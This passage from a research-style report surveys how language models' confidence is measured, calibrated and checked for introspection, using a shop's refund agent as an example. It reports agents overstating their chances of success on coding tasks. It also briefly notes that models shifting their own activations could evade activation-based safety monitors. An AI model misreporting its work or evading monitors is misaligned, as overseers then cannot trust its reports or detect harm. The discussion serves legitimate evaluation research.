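The last method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained models to state such a probability in 2022, and Tian and colleagues compared ways of getting it by prompting in 2023. Self-report works with any model and needs only one extra line of output or one short extra call. It is also the only direct way of the four to ask for what the shop wants, the probability that a statement is true. But the model produces the number the way it produces any other text, so a stated "95%" may not match its token probabilities or its consistency.

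The wording of the request can change the result. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 and, separately, let them answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. Under these rules, answering scores better than passing on average when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases with a rating of 90 or more. They may have rated themselves too highly or misapplied the scoring, but in these cases a monitor would infer high confidence from the rating and low confidence from the pass.

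### Why the four can disagree

| Method | What it estimates | Access | Calls | "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Chance of writing this exact string | Token probabilities | 1 | 0.20 |
| Vote share | Chance of giving this meaning again | Text | 10 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings | Text | 10 | 0.90 nats |
| Probe | Chance of the label used in training | Activations, labeled examples | 1 | 0.75 |
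| Self-report | Chance of being right, as stated by the model | Text | 1 or 2 | 0.95 |

The 0.20 and the 0.95 are compatible. The 0.20 means that the model writes this exact string only a fifth of the time, which is weak evidence about whether Canberra is the capital.

Ghosh and colleagues compared three of the methods on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After recalibration, self-report had an ECE of 0.033 and the probe 0.034, while agreement among ten samples had 0.068. By that measure agreement was the worst. By the Brier score it was the best, at 0.147, with the probe at 0.152 and self-report at 0.171. A standard decomposition of the Brier score explains the reversal:

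$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})$$

Reliability is a squared form of calibration error. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level is from the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$. Self-report was a little like the earlier model that always gives 70% confidence. It was well calibrated because it stayed close to the average, but its resolution was 0.032, half that of agreement (0.064). The study covers only models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are far less capable than current ones, and it leaves out token probabilities.

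Before recalibration, the models' self-reports barely correlated with the probes (0.086). Agreement and the probes matched moderately well, partly because the probes' labels came from the same samples. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) adds token probabilities to the comparison. For Qwen2.5-14B, higher token probabilities went with higher self-reports in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. A confidence score based on entropy was more weakly related to self-reports, often negatively. A monitor that averages these signals could therefore hide a disagreement worth investigating.

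### The next word, a statement, an action and a task

Even a single method gives different results depending on what it is applied to. In the sofa case, a model might reasonably give "No" a probability of 0.62 as the next word while being 97% sure that the general return period is 30 days, 90% sure that looking up the purchase date is a useful step, and only 70% sure that the customer will end up with the right decision.

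Confidence in an action differs from confidence in a statement because it depends on what the environment does. The shop's database may be down or out of date, and Lin and colleagues point out that predicting this may fall outside the model's training. Agreement is also harder to define, because differently written database queries may return the same result, and identical ones may return different results if the data has changed in between. Grouping actions by meaning therefore requires task-specific rules.

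An agent can also choose a sensible action for a request it has misunderstood. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents report two numbers at each step, one for their confidence in the action and one for their uncertainty about what the user wants. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may be quite sure how to search for shirts but not know what color or size the user wants.

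Confidence in single steps and in the whole task can even be wrong in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues recorded both in 512 runs of simulated household tasks by Qwen3.5-9B. The model's step ratings were too low throughout, by about 23 percentage points in the first ten steps and 31 in the last ten. Its forecasts for the whole task were 12 points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. (The step ratings may look worse than they were, because Lin and colleagues counted a step as right if it merely didn't take the agent further from the goal.)

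### Combining step scores over a task

A monitor that scores its confidence at every step still has to reduce those scores to one number for the run. The simplest rules take the last score, the lowest, the average or the product. *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?* (Mao, 2026) gives two seven-step runs that show how much the choice matters. In the run that succeeded, the scores stayed between 0.88 and 0.97. In the run that failed, they were 0.89, 0.92, 0.95, 0.61, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.91.

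| Rule | Run that succeeded | Run that failed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.94 | 0.91 | The final rating already reflects earlier trouble |
| Lowest | 0.88 | 0.61 | One bad step ruins the task |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.88 | Good steps make up for bad ones |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.39 | Every step must succeed, independently of the others |

The dip at step four barely shows in the last score or the average. Mao catches it with a rule that flags any drop of more than 0.25 from one step to the next. But an agent can recover from a dip. If the shop's agent searches with the wrong order number, notices and searches again, judging the run by its lowest score still marks it as a failure. The lowest score is also unreliable when the agent makes the decisive mistake with high confidence. In the household runs, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence at its first wrong step was 0.86, and only 10%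 of the runs with an error still succeeded.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) tested three of the rules on an ordinary agent doing such household tasks. The ECE was 0.306 for the last score, 0.286 for the average and 0.255 for the lowest. Agents tend to be overconfident, and the lowest score can never be above the other two, so it may be better calibrated simply because it is lower. The result therefore doesn't show that the weakest step decides the outcome.

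The product looks the most principled, but Lin and colleagues show with a coin toss that it can fail even if every step score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose both steps of a task succeed if the same coin lands heads. Each has a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the product is still 0.25 and the task never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the true value is

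$$P(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

In the household runs, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of the runs got through those steps without an error. The product was too low because steps tended to succeed or fail together. Multiplying overconfident ratings instead of actual success rates can make the product too high.

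A product also shrinks with every step, which can make it look more informative than it is. In Matsnev's household tests with GPT-5.1, the average rating had an AUROC of 0.65, the lowest 0.71, the last 0.85 and the product 0.91. When Matsnev replaced all the ratings with random numbers, the product still scored 0.92. Failed runs were longer, so the product mostly reflected the number of steps. (Matsnev's written formula takes a root that would cancel most of this effect, so the scores probably come from the plain product.) Anyone testing a combined score should therefore check that it predicts the outcome better than the step count does. For Qwen3.5-9B, Lin and colleagues found that the step number alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the model's own forecast. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on short question-answering runs, the forecast did better than the step number.

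Other methods track how confidence changes over time. Mao describes one for reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. It mixes the token-based score $r_t$ of each step with the confidence carried over from the step before:

$$c_t = \delta r_t + (1 - \delta)\, c_{t-1}$$

With $\delta = 0.4$, a score of 0.9 after a confidence of 0.5 gives a new confidence of 0.66, so low confidence early on lowers later confidence. On math problems with Qwen3-8B, this method had an ECE of 0.036, compared with 0.122 for self-consistency and 0.140 for averaged token probabilities. On causal reasoning questions, the ECE fell from 0.126 with averaged token probabilities to 0.051 with this method. However, the log score, which reflects ranking as well as calibration, hardly changed (0.552 and 0.549), so the method may not be much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For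 agents, Mao proposes lowering the carried-over confidence if a tool's result contradicts the model's prediction, but has not tested this.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) score whole agent runs and train the combination rule instead of choosing one. They compute 48 features from a run's token probabilities, such as the change between steps, the variation within a step and the number of steps, and fit a logistic regression to runs with known outcomes. On simple factual questions, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the last step's token probabilities and 0.66 for self-report. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, it cut the ECE from 0.66 for self-report to 0.03, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The agents failed most of those questions, and the regression had mainly learned to give low scores.

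## How reliable self-reported confidence is

Self-report is cheap and works with any model, so a team that uses a commercial model will probably rely on it. Its reliability depends heavily on the task. On short factual questions, a good model's ratings can separate its right answers from its wrong ones quite well. On long coding tasks, models from late 2025 gave success estimates that averaged two to three and a half times their actual success rates, and the estimates were hardly higher for successes than for failures. Training can remove much of this overconfidence, but teaching a model to notice the mistakes it makes with full confidence is much harder.

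### The early studies

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models can identify which questions they can answer. Their large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know", from the question alone. These estimates partly generalized to new kinds of tasks but were less well calibrated on them.

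This work's two main measures are P(True), the token probability described earlier, and P(IK), which comes from a classifier added to the model. Neither is a number that the model writes, although people often cite the work as evidence that models can report their confidence.

Tian and colleagues tested written confidence in 2023. Models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude are trained on human ratings of their answers, which shifts their token probabilities toward text that people like and can make those probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence. On questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions, the confidence these models wrote was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often cutting the ECE by about half. However, training had already degraded the token probabilities used as the baseline, and a model whose ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.15 still has an average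 gap of 15 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

### Short factual questions

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families the same 100 trivia questions and had them write a confidence rating with each answer. After they corrected mistakes in the answer key, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three additional answers had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790, and combining it with the ratings did not reliably improve the results.

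Repeated errors explain much of the gap. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three additional answers repeated the mistake. Agreement gives such an error the same top score as a unanimous right answer. Even if every right answer had been unanimous, the AUROC could not have exceeded

$$\frac{5}{9} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.78$$

The written ratings must have been lower for the repeated errors too. A single error rated as highly as the median right answer would have lowered the score by 0.056, but the score was 0.956, only 0.044 below perfect. This result is encouraging, but it rests on nine errors by one model and eight by the other. Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse with small Qwen models, whose self-reports were less informative than agreement among ten answers.

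Confidence ratings also depend on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a cutoff of 0.8, these shifts changed 4% to 9% of the decisions. The ratings were also less useful for longer text. Among 100 claims from biographies, those that the evidence supported had only modestly higher ratings than those it contradicted.

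At the other extreme, Yax and colleagues found almost no relationship between self-reports and accuracy in ten small open models, with an average correlation of 0.04 across the models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. But the test conditions were harsh. The models had to give their confidence as a percentage before answering, without any reasoning, and the prompt lacked the chat format that most of them were trained on. A shop that asks a larger model to rate an answer it has just written is working under conditions closer to those in the study by Meyer and colleagues.

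### Most ratings fall on three numbers

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use very few of the available values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) collected ratings from six models released between April 2025 and early 2026, using 3,136 questions on general knowledge, grade-school math and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

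| Model | Most common rating | Share of ratings | Top three ratings | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

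The favorite numbers promise too much. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it gave a rating of 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, compared with 78% of all its answers, so a rating of 100 from this model meant practically nothing. (Dai and Wang also give Gemini's ratings an AUROC of 0.79. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, which would limit it to about 0.57 if all the questions were pooled. Averaging over the three question sets may explain some of the difference.)

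This clustering makes it hard to choose a cutoff. If a model gives almost every draft a confidence score of 90, 95 or 100, moving the shop's cutoff from 91 to 94 changes hardly anything, but moving it from 94 to 96 might send half the drafts back for a recheck.

Dai and Wang also varied the scale. A scale from 0 to 20 gave every model a higher M-ratio than the usual 0 to 100, and a scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest. The advantage of 0 to 20 persisted when they added randomness to two models' answers or reworded GPT-5.2's instructions.

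It is less certain that the shorter scale makes the models better at judging their own answers. The standard method calculates d′ from the answers and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings, but Dai and Wang's formulas calculate both from the ratings. They also count a rating as high if it is above a fixed fraction of the scale. If that fraction is 0.9, only 10 counts as high on a scale from 0 to 10, while 19 and 20 both count on a scale from 0 to 20, so some of the gain may come from where the cutoff falls. Switching to 0 to 20 is easy, so the shop could try both scales on past cases and compare the AUROCs.

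The models adapted poorly to unusual scales. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence, 95% corresponds to 98 and 50% to 80. The models kept their ratings near the top instead of spreading them out, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 possible ratings are multiples of five, but every model chose one of them at least 58% of the time. Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range in 21% of its replies. The ratings seem to depend partly on which numbers are common in text, not only on how sure the model is.

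### Predicting success on coding tasks

An agent needs to judge whether it can complete a task, which is a different skill from rating its confidence in a trivia answer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this on 1,140 short Python tasks with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt, then tried the task in a separate run. The instructions warned that a failure would be a very costly mistake.

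Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still rank the tasks by how likely they were to succeed better than chance. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell and AUROC rose with capability. Barkan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, because a model allowed to reason could have solved the task before giving its forecast. Models in normal use might therefore forecast better.

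A second experiment tested whether experience of failure helps. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task, and could accept or decline. A correct solution earned \$1 and a failure cost \$1. The earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the context. If a model's true chance of success is $p$, accepting earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 - (1 - p) \cdot 1 = 2p - 1$$

dollars. A model that estimates 80% expects to earn 60 cents, but if its real chance is 50% it will earn nothing on average. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that the real chance was exactly 50%. Half the tasks were ones that all the models had solved, and half were ones that all had failed. A perfect judge would accept half of them and earn 50 cents per contract offered.

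By the fifth of nine contracts, the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, hardly changed its estimates and made about zero profit. All the models were still overconfident after the ninth contract, although they could see their own failures and the instructions told them to treat each one as a sign of overconfidence. Those that earned more did so mainly by declining more work, as they had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do.

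Each model accepted nearly all contracts for which its estimate was above a certain level and declined nearly all the others, so the losses came from inflated estimates, not from ignoring them. Barkan and colleagues take this as some evidence that models report their confidence reliably. However, each model wrote its decision right after its estimate, in the same reply, and may just have made the decision match what it had already written. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for the rating and the decision separately, their small models often declined despite a high confidence rating.

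### Judging work in progress and finished work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better once they have seen how the work is going. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems that take many tool calls to fix. Ten models estimated their chance of success after every tool call and again after submitting their solution.

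All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose over the first steps because their estimates climbed faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. It then fell below its starting value as the estimates for the failed tasks caught up. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking the tasks as they worked, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it.

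In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models from around the end of 2025 on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model worked on the task, and a second copy estimated its chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the code but not run or change it. Afterward, it could also see the finished changes. In an "adversarial" variant, the second copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

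| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, finished work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, finished work, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, despite having less information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished work didn't help.

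Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model gave a 45% chance of success because the setting's exact name would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading the finished code, it gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. A polite, well-organized refusal to take back a sofa could mislead a monitor in the same way.

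Looking for bugs gave the best calibration. It cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, while raising the cost of a check from \$0.23 to \$0.52. But when a model succeeds on a third of its tasks and predicts success on most of them, anything that lowers its estimates will improve its calibration. A better test is whether the estimates fall more for failures than for successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex they fell about equally, by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes. For Claude they fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and for Gemini by 18 and 5. Claude and Gemini may therefore have found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant.

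For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple correction worked better than the bug search. Platt scaling fits a curve to past estimates $s$ and their outcomes,

$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the probe. This brought the ECE down to 0.01. With a positive $a$, however, the curve never changes the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected model gives most tasks a chance near 35%, so, like the model that always outputs 70%, it is little help in deciding which solutions to check.

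Kaddour and colleagues also had the second copy judge work a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, well below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell about as much in runs that succeeded (46 points) as in runs that failed (38 points). An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned runs that were going to succeed at least as often as runs that were going to fail.

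This looks like the opposite of the growing overconfidence in the Sonnet models, but the two studies put different questions to the models. Barkan and colleagues had each agent estimate its own chance of success as it worked. Kaddour and colleagues gave a partial record to a fresh copy of the model and told it to look for signs of confusion, an instruction that may itself have produced some of the doubt. In both studies, average confidence was a poor guide to whether a given run would succeed.

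Asking several models doesn't necessarily help either. When the three models predicted before the work began whether a task would succeed, they agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

### Models that underestimate themselves

Some self-reports are too low. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as month-end stock prices and interest rate decisions. The test checked whether a model already knows the outcomes that an investor wants it to "predict" from past data. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave the right answer for 76% of the facts but claimed to know only 38%. It was right on 61% of those it said it did not know, compared with about 27% for guessing. Most of the other leading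 models also understated their knowledge.

If these figures all cover the same questions, GPT-5 must have been right on nearly every fact it claimed to know:

$$\frac{0.76 - 0.62 \times 0.61}{0.38} \approx 1.0$$

The model was then very reliable when it said "I know" but not when it said "I don't know", possibly because it reserved "know" for near-certainty. The claims also depended on how the question was framed. When Nie told the models to answer as of a past date, most of their claims to know the outcome disappeared, but their accuracy stayed the same.

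The newest evidence, on models from the second half of 2026, comes from a quick experiment published on December 5 in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026). Variengien asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, a much smaller one, gave themselves similar scores. Letting models use the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. When models did revise their estimates, they mostly did so because they had worked out how recent their training data was and concluded that they must be a newer model.

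Variengien suggests that what the models report about themselves comes from text about earlier AI systems, not from their own performance in training. This is plausible because a new model's training data contains a lot about its predecessors and little about itself. The models in the experiment also could not identify their own version or size, and a model that identifies itself as an older one will naturally predict the older model's score.

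But a model that underestimates its general ability can still be overconfident about a particular piece of work. In Yang and colleagues' household simulations, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were among the models that generally predicted near-complete success before they started. A model answers a general question about its ability using its training text about AI systems, while a plausible draft in its context makes it more likely to approve the work. The shop therefore shouldn't raise all of a newer model's ratings on the assumption that it is underconfident. It needs to use its own cases to measure whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and it should repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

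### What training can fix

Platt scaling corrects a model's confidence scores without changing the model. Training the model can also change which answers get high confidence. Yax and colleagues examined what models learn from such training.

They used questions from science, medicine and arithmetic, some of them in versions with both four and ten options, which made five datasets. They trained the ten models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on each question, meaning the probability they gave to the right option. The training adjusted each model through a small set of added weights and fitted a probe to its final activations. It minimized the squared gap

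$$(\text{predicted accuracy} - \text{actual accuracy})^2$$

The test questions came from categories that the training had left out, such as ophthalmology in the medical set. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, and it rose for every model and dataset. (The trained models gave their predictions through the probe, not in writing, so part of the gain may come from the change of method. The added weights also left the models unable to answer questions, so an agent would need the original model as well.)

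The overall improvement combines two different skills. On arithmetic, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical questions, its predictions correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94), which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, than with accuracy (0.81). For those questions, the model had mostly learned to report how firmly it would choose an option, whether or not that option was correct.

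Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training questions in meaning, the more closely the predictions matched consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, since they used multiplication by a single digit and the training had covered harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction. The medical test used a new specialty. The subject itself did not cause the difference between the two tests. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. The predictions of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency everywhere, even on arithmetic.

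A small example shows why this misses confident errors. Suppose the earlier model that put 97% on one of four options, for a consistency of 0.88, does so on ten unfamiliar questions. Its accuracy is 0.97 on the eight where that option is right and 0.01 on the two where it is wrong. A predictor that can see only the consistency has to give all ten the same number. The number that minimizes the squared gap is the average:

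$$0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.78$$

The two wrong answers get the same 78% confidence as the eight right ones, so a rule that rechecks everything below 70% doesn't recheck either. More training on the same questions wouldn't help unless it taught the model something about the new topic. Qwen3.5-9B's medical results show this pattern. The model gave high predictions to many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option. Its accuracy on many questions was near zero, but it never predicted less than 25%, the level of random guessing.

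Yax and colleagues argue that this limit may be hard to avoid. A model may hold a falsehood from its training data as firmly as a truth, and there may be nothing inside the model that distinguishes the two. They cite research in which people's confidence in what they saw also followed the consistency of their judgments more closely than their accuracy. What the models learned about arithmetic is more like what an observer learns from watching someone solve many sums and seeing which kinds they get wrong. Meyer and colleagues' results are more hopeful, since their models gave lower ratings to mistakes that the models repeated three times. But a model with an 80% chance of making a given mistake will repeat it three times in a row about half the time, so those may not have been the firmly held errors that Yax and colleagues describe.

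Reinforcement learning can train the written rating directly. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers and the training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence then has no effect on the reward, so nothing discourages it from writing 99% every time. In 2025, Damani and colleagues added a penalty for poor calibration. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states, the reward is

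$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the model's real chance of being right is $p$, its average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being correct. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 95% earns about 0.24. The first part of the reward is needed because a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%. With the full reward, that strategy earns 0, while an honest attempt earns $p^2$ on average.

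Damani and colleagues found that this training improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data. This doesn't conflict with Yax and colleagues' findings. A model can become better calibrated on a new task by basing its confidence on how consistently it gives the same answer, or just by lowering all its ratings, and still give high confidence to errors it makes every time. The reward can correct such an error only if the training includes similar questions with the right answers.

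For the furniture shop, this makes its own records the most useful training material. Suppose the agent consistently assumes that the return period starts on the day of purchase, but the shop counts from the day of delivery. General training in calibration gives the agent no reason to doubt its assumption. From a few hundred past refusals and their outcomes, the shop could learn that confident answers about late deliveries are often wrong. It could then use those records to retrain an open model or to fit a separate correction for that type of question. The correction would work only for questions similar to the recorded ones, and a policy change could make it out of date immediately.

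## Whether a model's report reflects its internal state

Fitting a correction to past cases makes an agent's confidence ratings more accurate, but it doesn't show where the ratings come from. A rating of 60% can be good in three separate ways. It is predictive if answers with this rating are right about 60% of the time. It is faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. It is introspective if the model arrived at it by reading its own internal state.

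A model's confidence rating can predict whether its answer is right without being based on introspection. Suppose 100 customers ask the furniture shop's agent about returning ordinary purchases, and another 100 ask about returning holiday purchases. The agent answers 95 of the ordinary questions and 60 of the holiday questions correctly. It rates its confidence at 95% for every ordinary answer and 60% for every holiday answer. These ratings are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.75. But a new employee who had seen last year's results could produce the same ratings by looking for the word "holiday", and the model may be doing only that.

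If the agent would wrongly refuse one of the holiday customers in ten runs out of ten, its internal confidence is 100% by the usual measure, agreement among repeated answers. A rating of 60% is then unfaithful, but it is more useful to the shop than a faithful rating would be, because the refusal is wrong. Even a faithful rating needn't be introspective, because the wording of a question helps predict how much a model's answers will vary, as the word classifier in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues showed.

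### The argument that models can introspect

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspective awareness. They can serve as the premises of the argument:

1. The model's description of its internal state is accurate.
2. The description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. The influence runs inside the model, not through text that the model has already written and can read.
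4. The model registers the fact that it is in that state before describing it.

The last premise excludes true reports that a model makes without first recognizing anything about itself. For example, researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with the ordinary opening "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then leads it to say "love".

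In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately a model reports its internal state. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and try to change it. A model read sentences about moral and immoral behavior while the researchers recorded its activations $h$. They chose a direction $w$ in the activations, computed the score $w \cdot h$ for each sentence, and labeled sentences with high scores 1 and those with low scores 0. The model then saw a list of labeled sentences and had to label a new one.

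Llama 3.1 8B got better at this with more examples. It did best on a direction that separates moral from immoral sentences, and worse, though still fairly well, on directions with no obvious meaning. Its accuracy stayed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve, and Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

The researchers also asked models to move their activations toward a given label. Models could do this when they wrote the sentence themselves, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied it. The difference matters for safety because some monitors use a model's activations to detect harmful behavior. A model that could shift its activations whatever the text might evade them.

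### Two games without self-reports

A model's training text contains many descriptions of people being unsure, so a convincing statement of doubt is weak evidence about the model's internal state. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided relying on such statements by adapting methods from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by declining a trial. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate does on some questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, without having to state its confidence. The goal is for the team to get as many right answers as possible.

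Ackerman tested whether models chose to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly was never above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's earlier token probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. So the choices followed something like internal uncertainty, but loosely.

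The visible signs often predicted the choices just as well, and the models sometimes misread them. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at answering them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever raised the team's score above what the better teammate would have achieved alone.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said. Because answers also change for no good reason, a neutral version says only that the earlier response was lost. If $c_g$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $c_n$ the share in the neutral version, the score is

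$$\frac{c_g - c_n}{1 - c_n}$$

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version scores 0.5, about as high as the best models scored. Ackerman also tested other explanations, such as models picking at random or choosing something implausible. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these explanations could account for.

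The models changed their answers more often when they had been less certain. This fits badly with self-prediction, because a model that can predict its answer should avoid it most reliably when it is sure what that answer would be.

### Concepts injected into the activations

Both games provide only correlational evidence. To test whether an internal state causes a report, Lindsey changed the state directly, using a method called concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, leaving a representation of the concept "bread". Lindsey then told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought, asked whether they detected one, and added the concept to their activations in some trials. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the models couldn't use it to tell whether a thought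 had been injected.

Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, which rules out the possibility that the model noticed the concept in its own text. Injections also didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

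In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly affected the output, even though the model reported not detecting it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what an agent might need. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations for the earlier text, the model tended to answer that the word was intended. The model apparently used its earlier activations, as well as the transcript, to determine whether the word was its own.

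These results support the premises about causation and about an internal route, at least for some concepts some of the time. Lindsey acknowledges that they don't directly demonstrate the last premise, that the model registers its own state. The results also concern concepts rather than confidence, so a model that sometimes detects an injected concept such as "bread" may still base its confidence ratings on the wording of the question.

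### Privileged access and second-order computation

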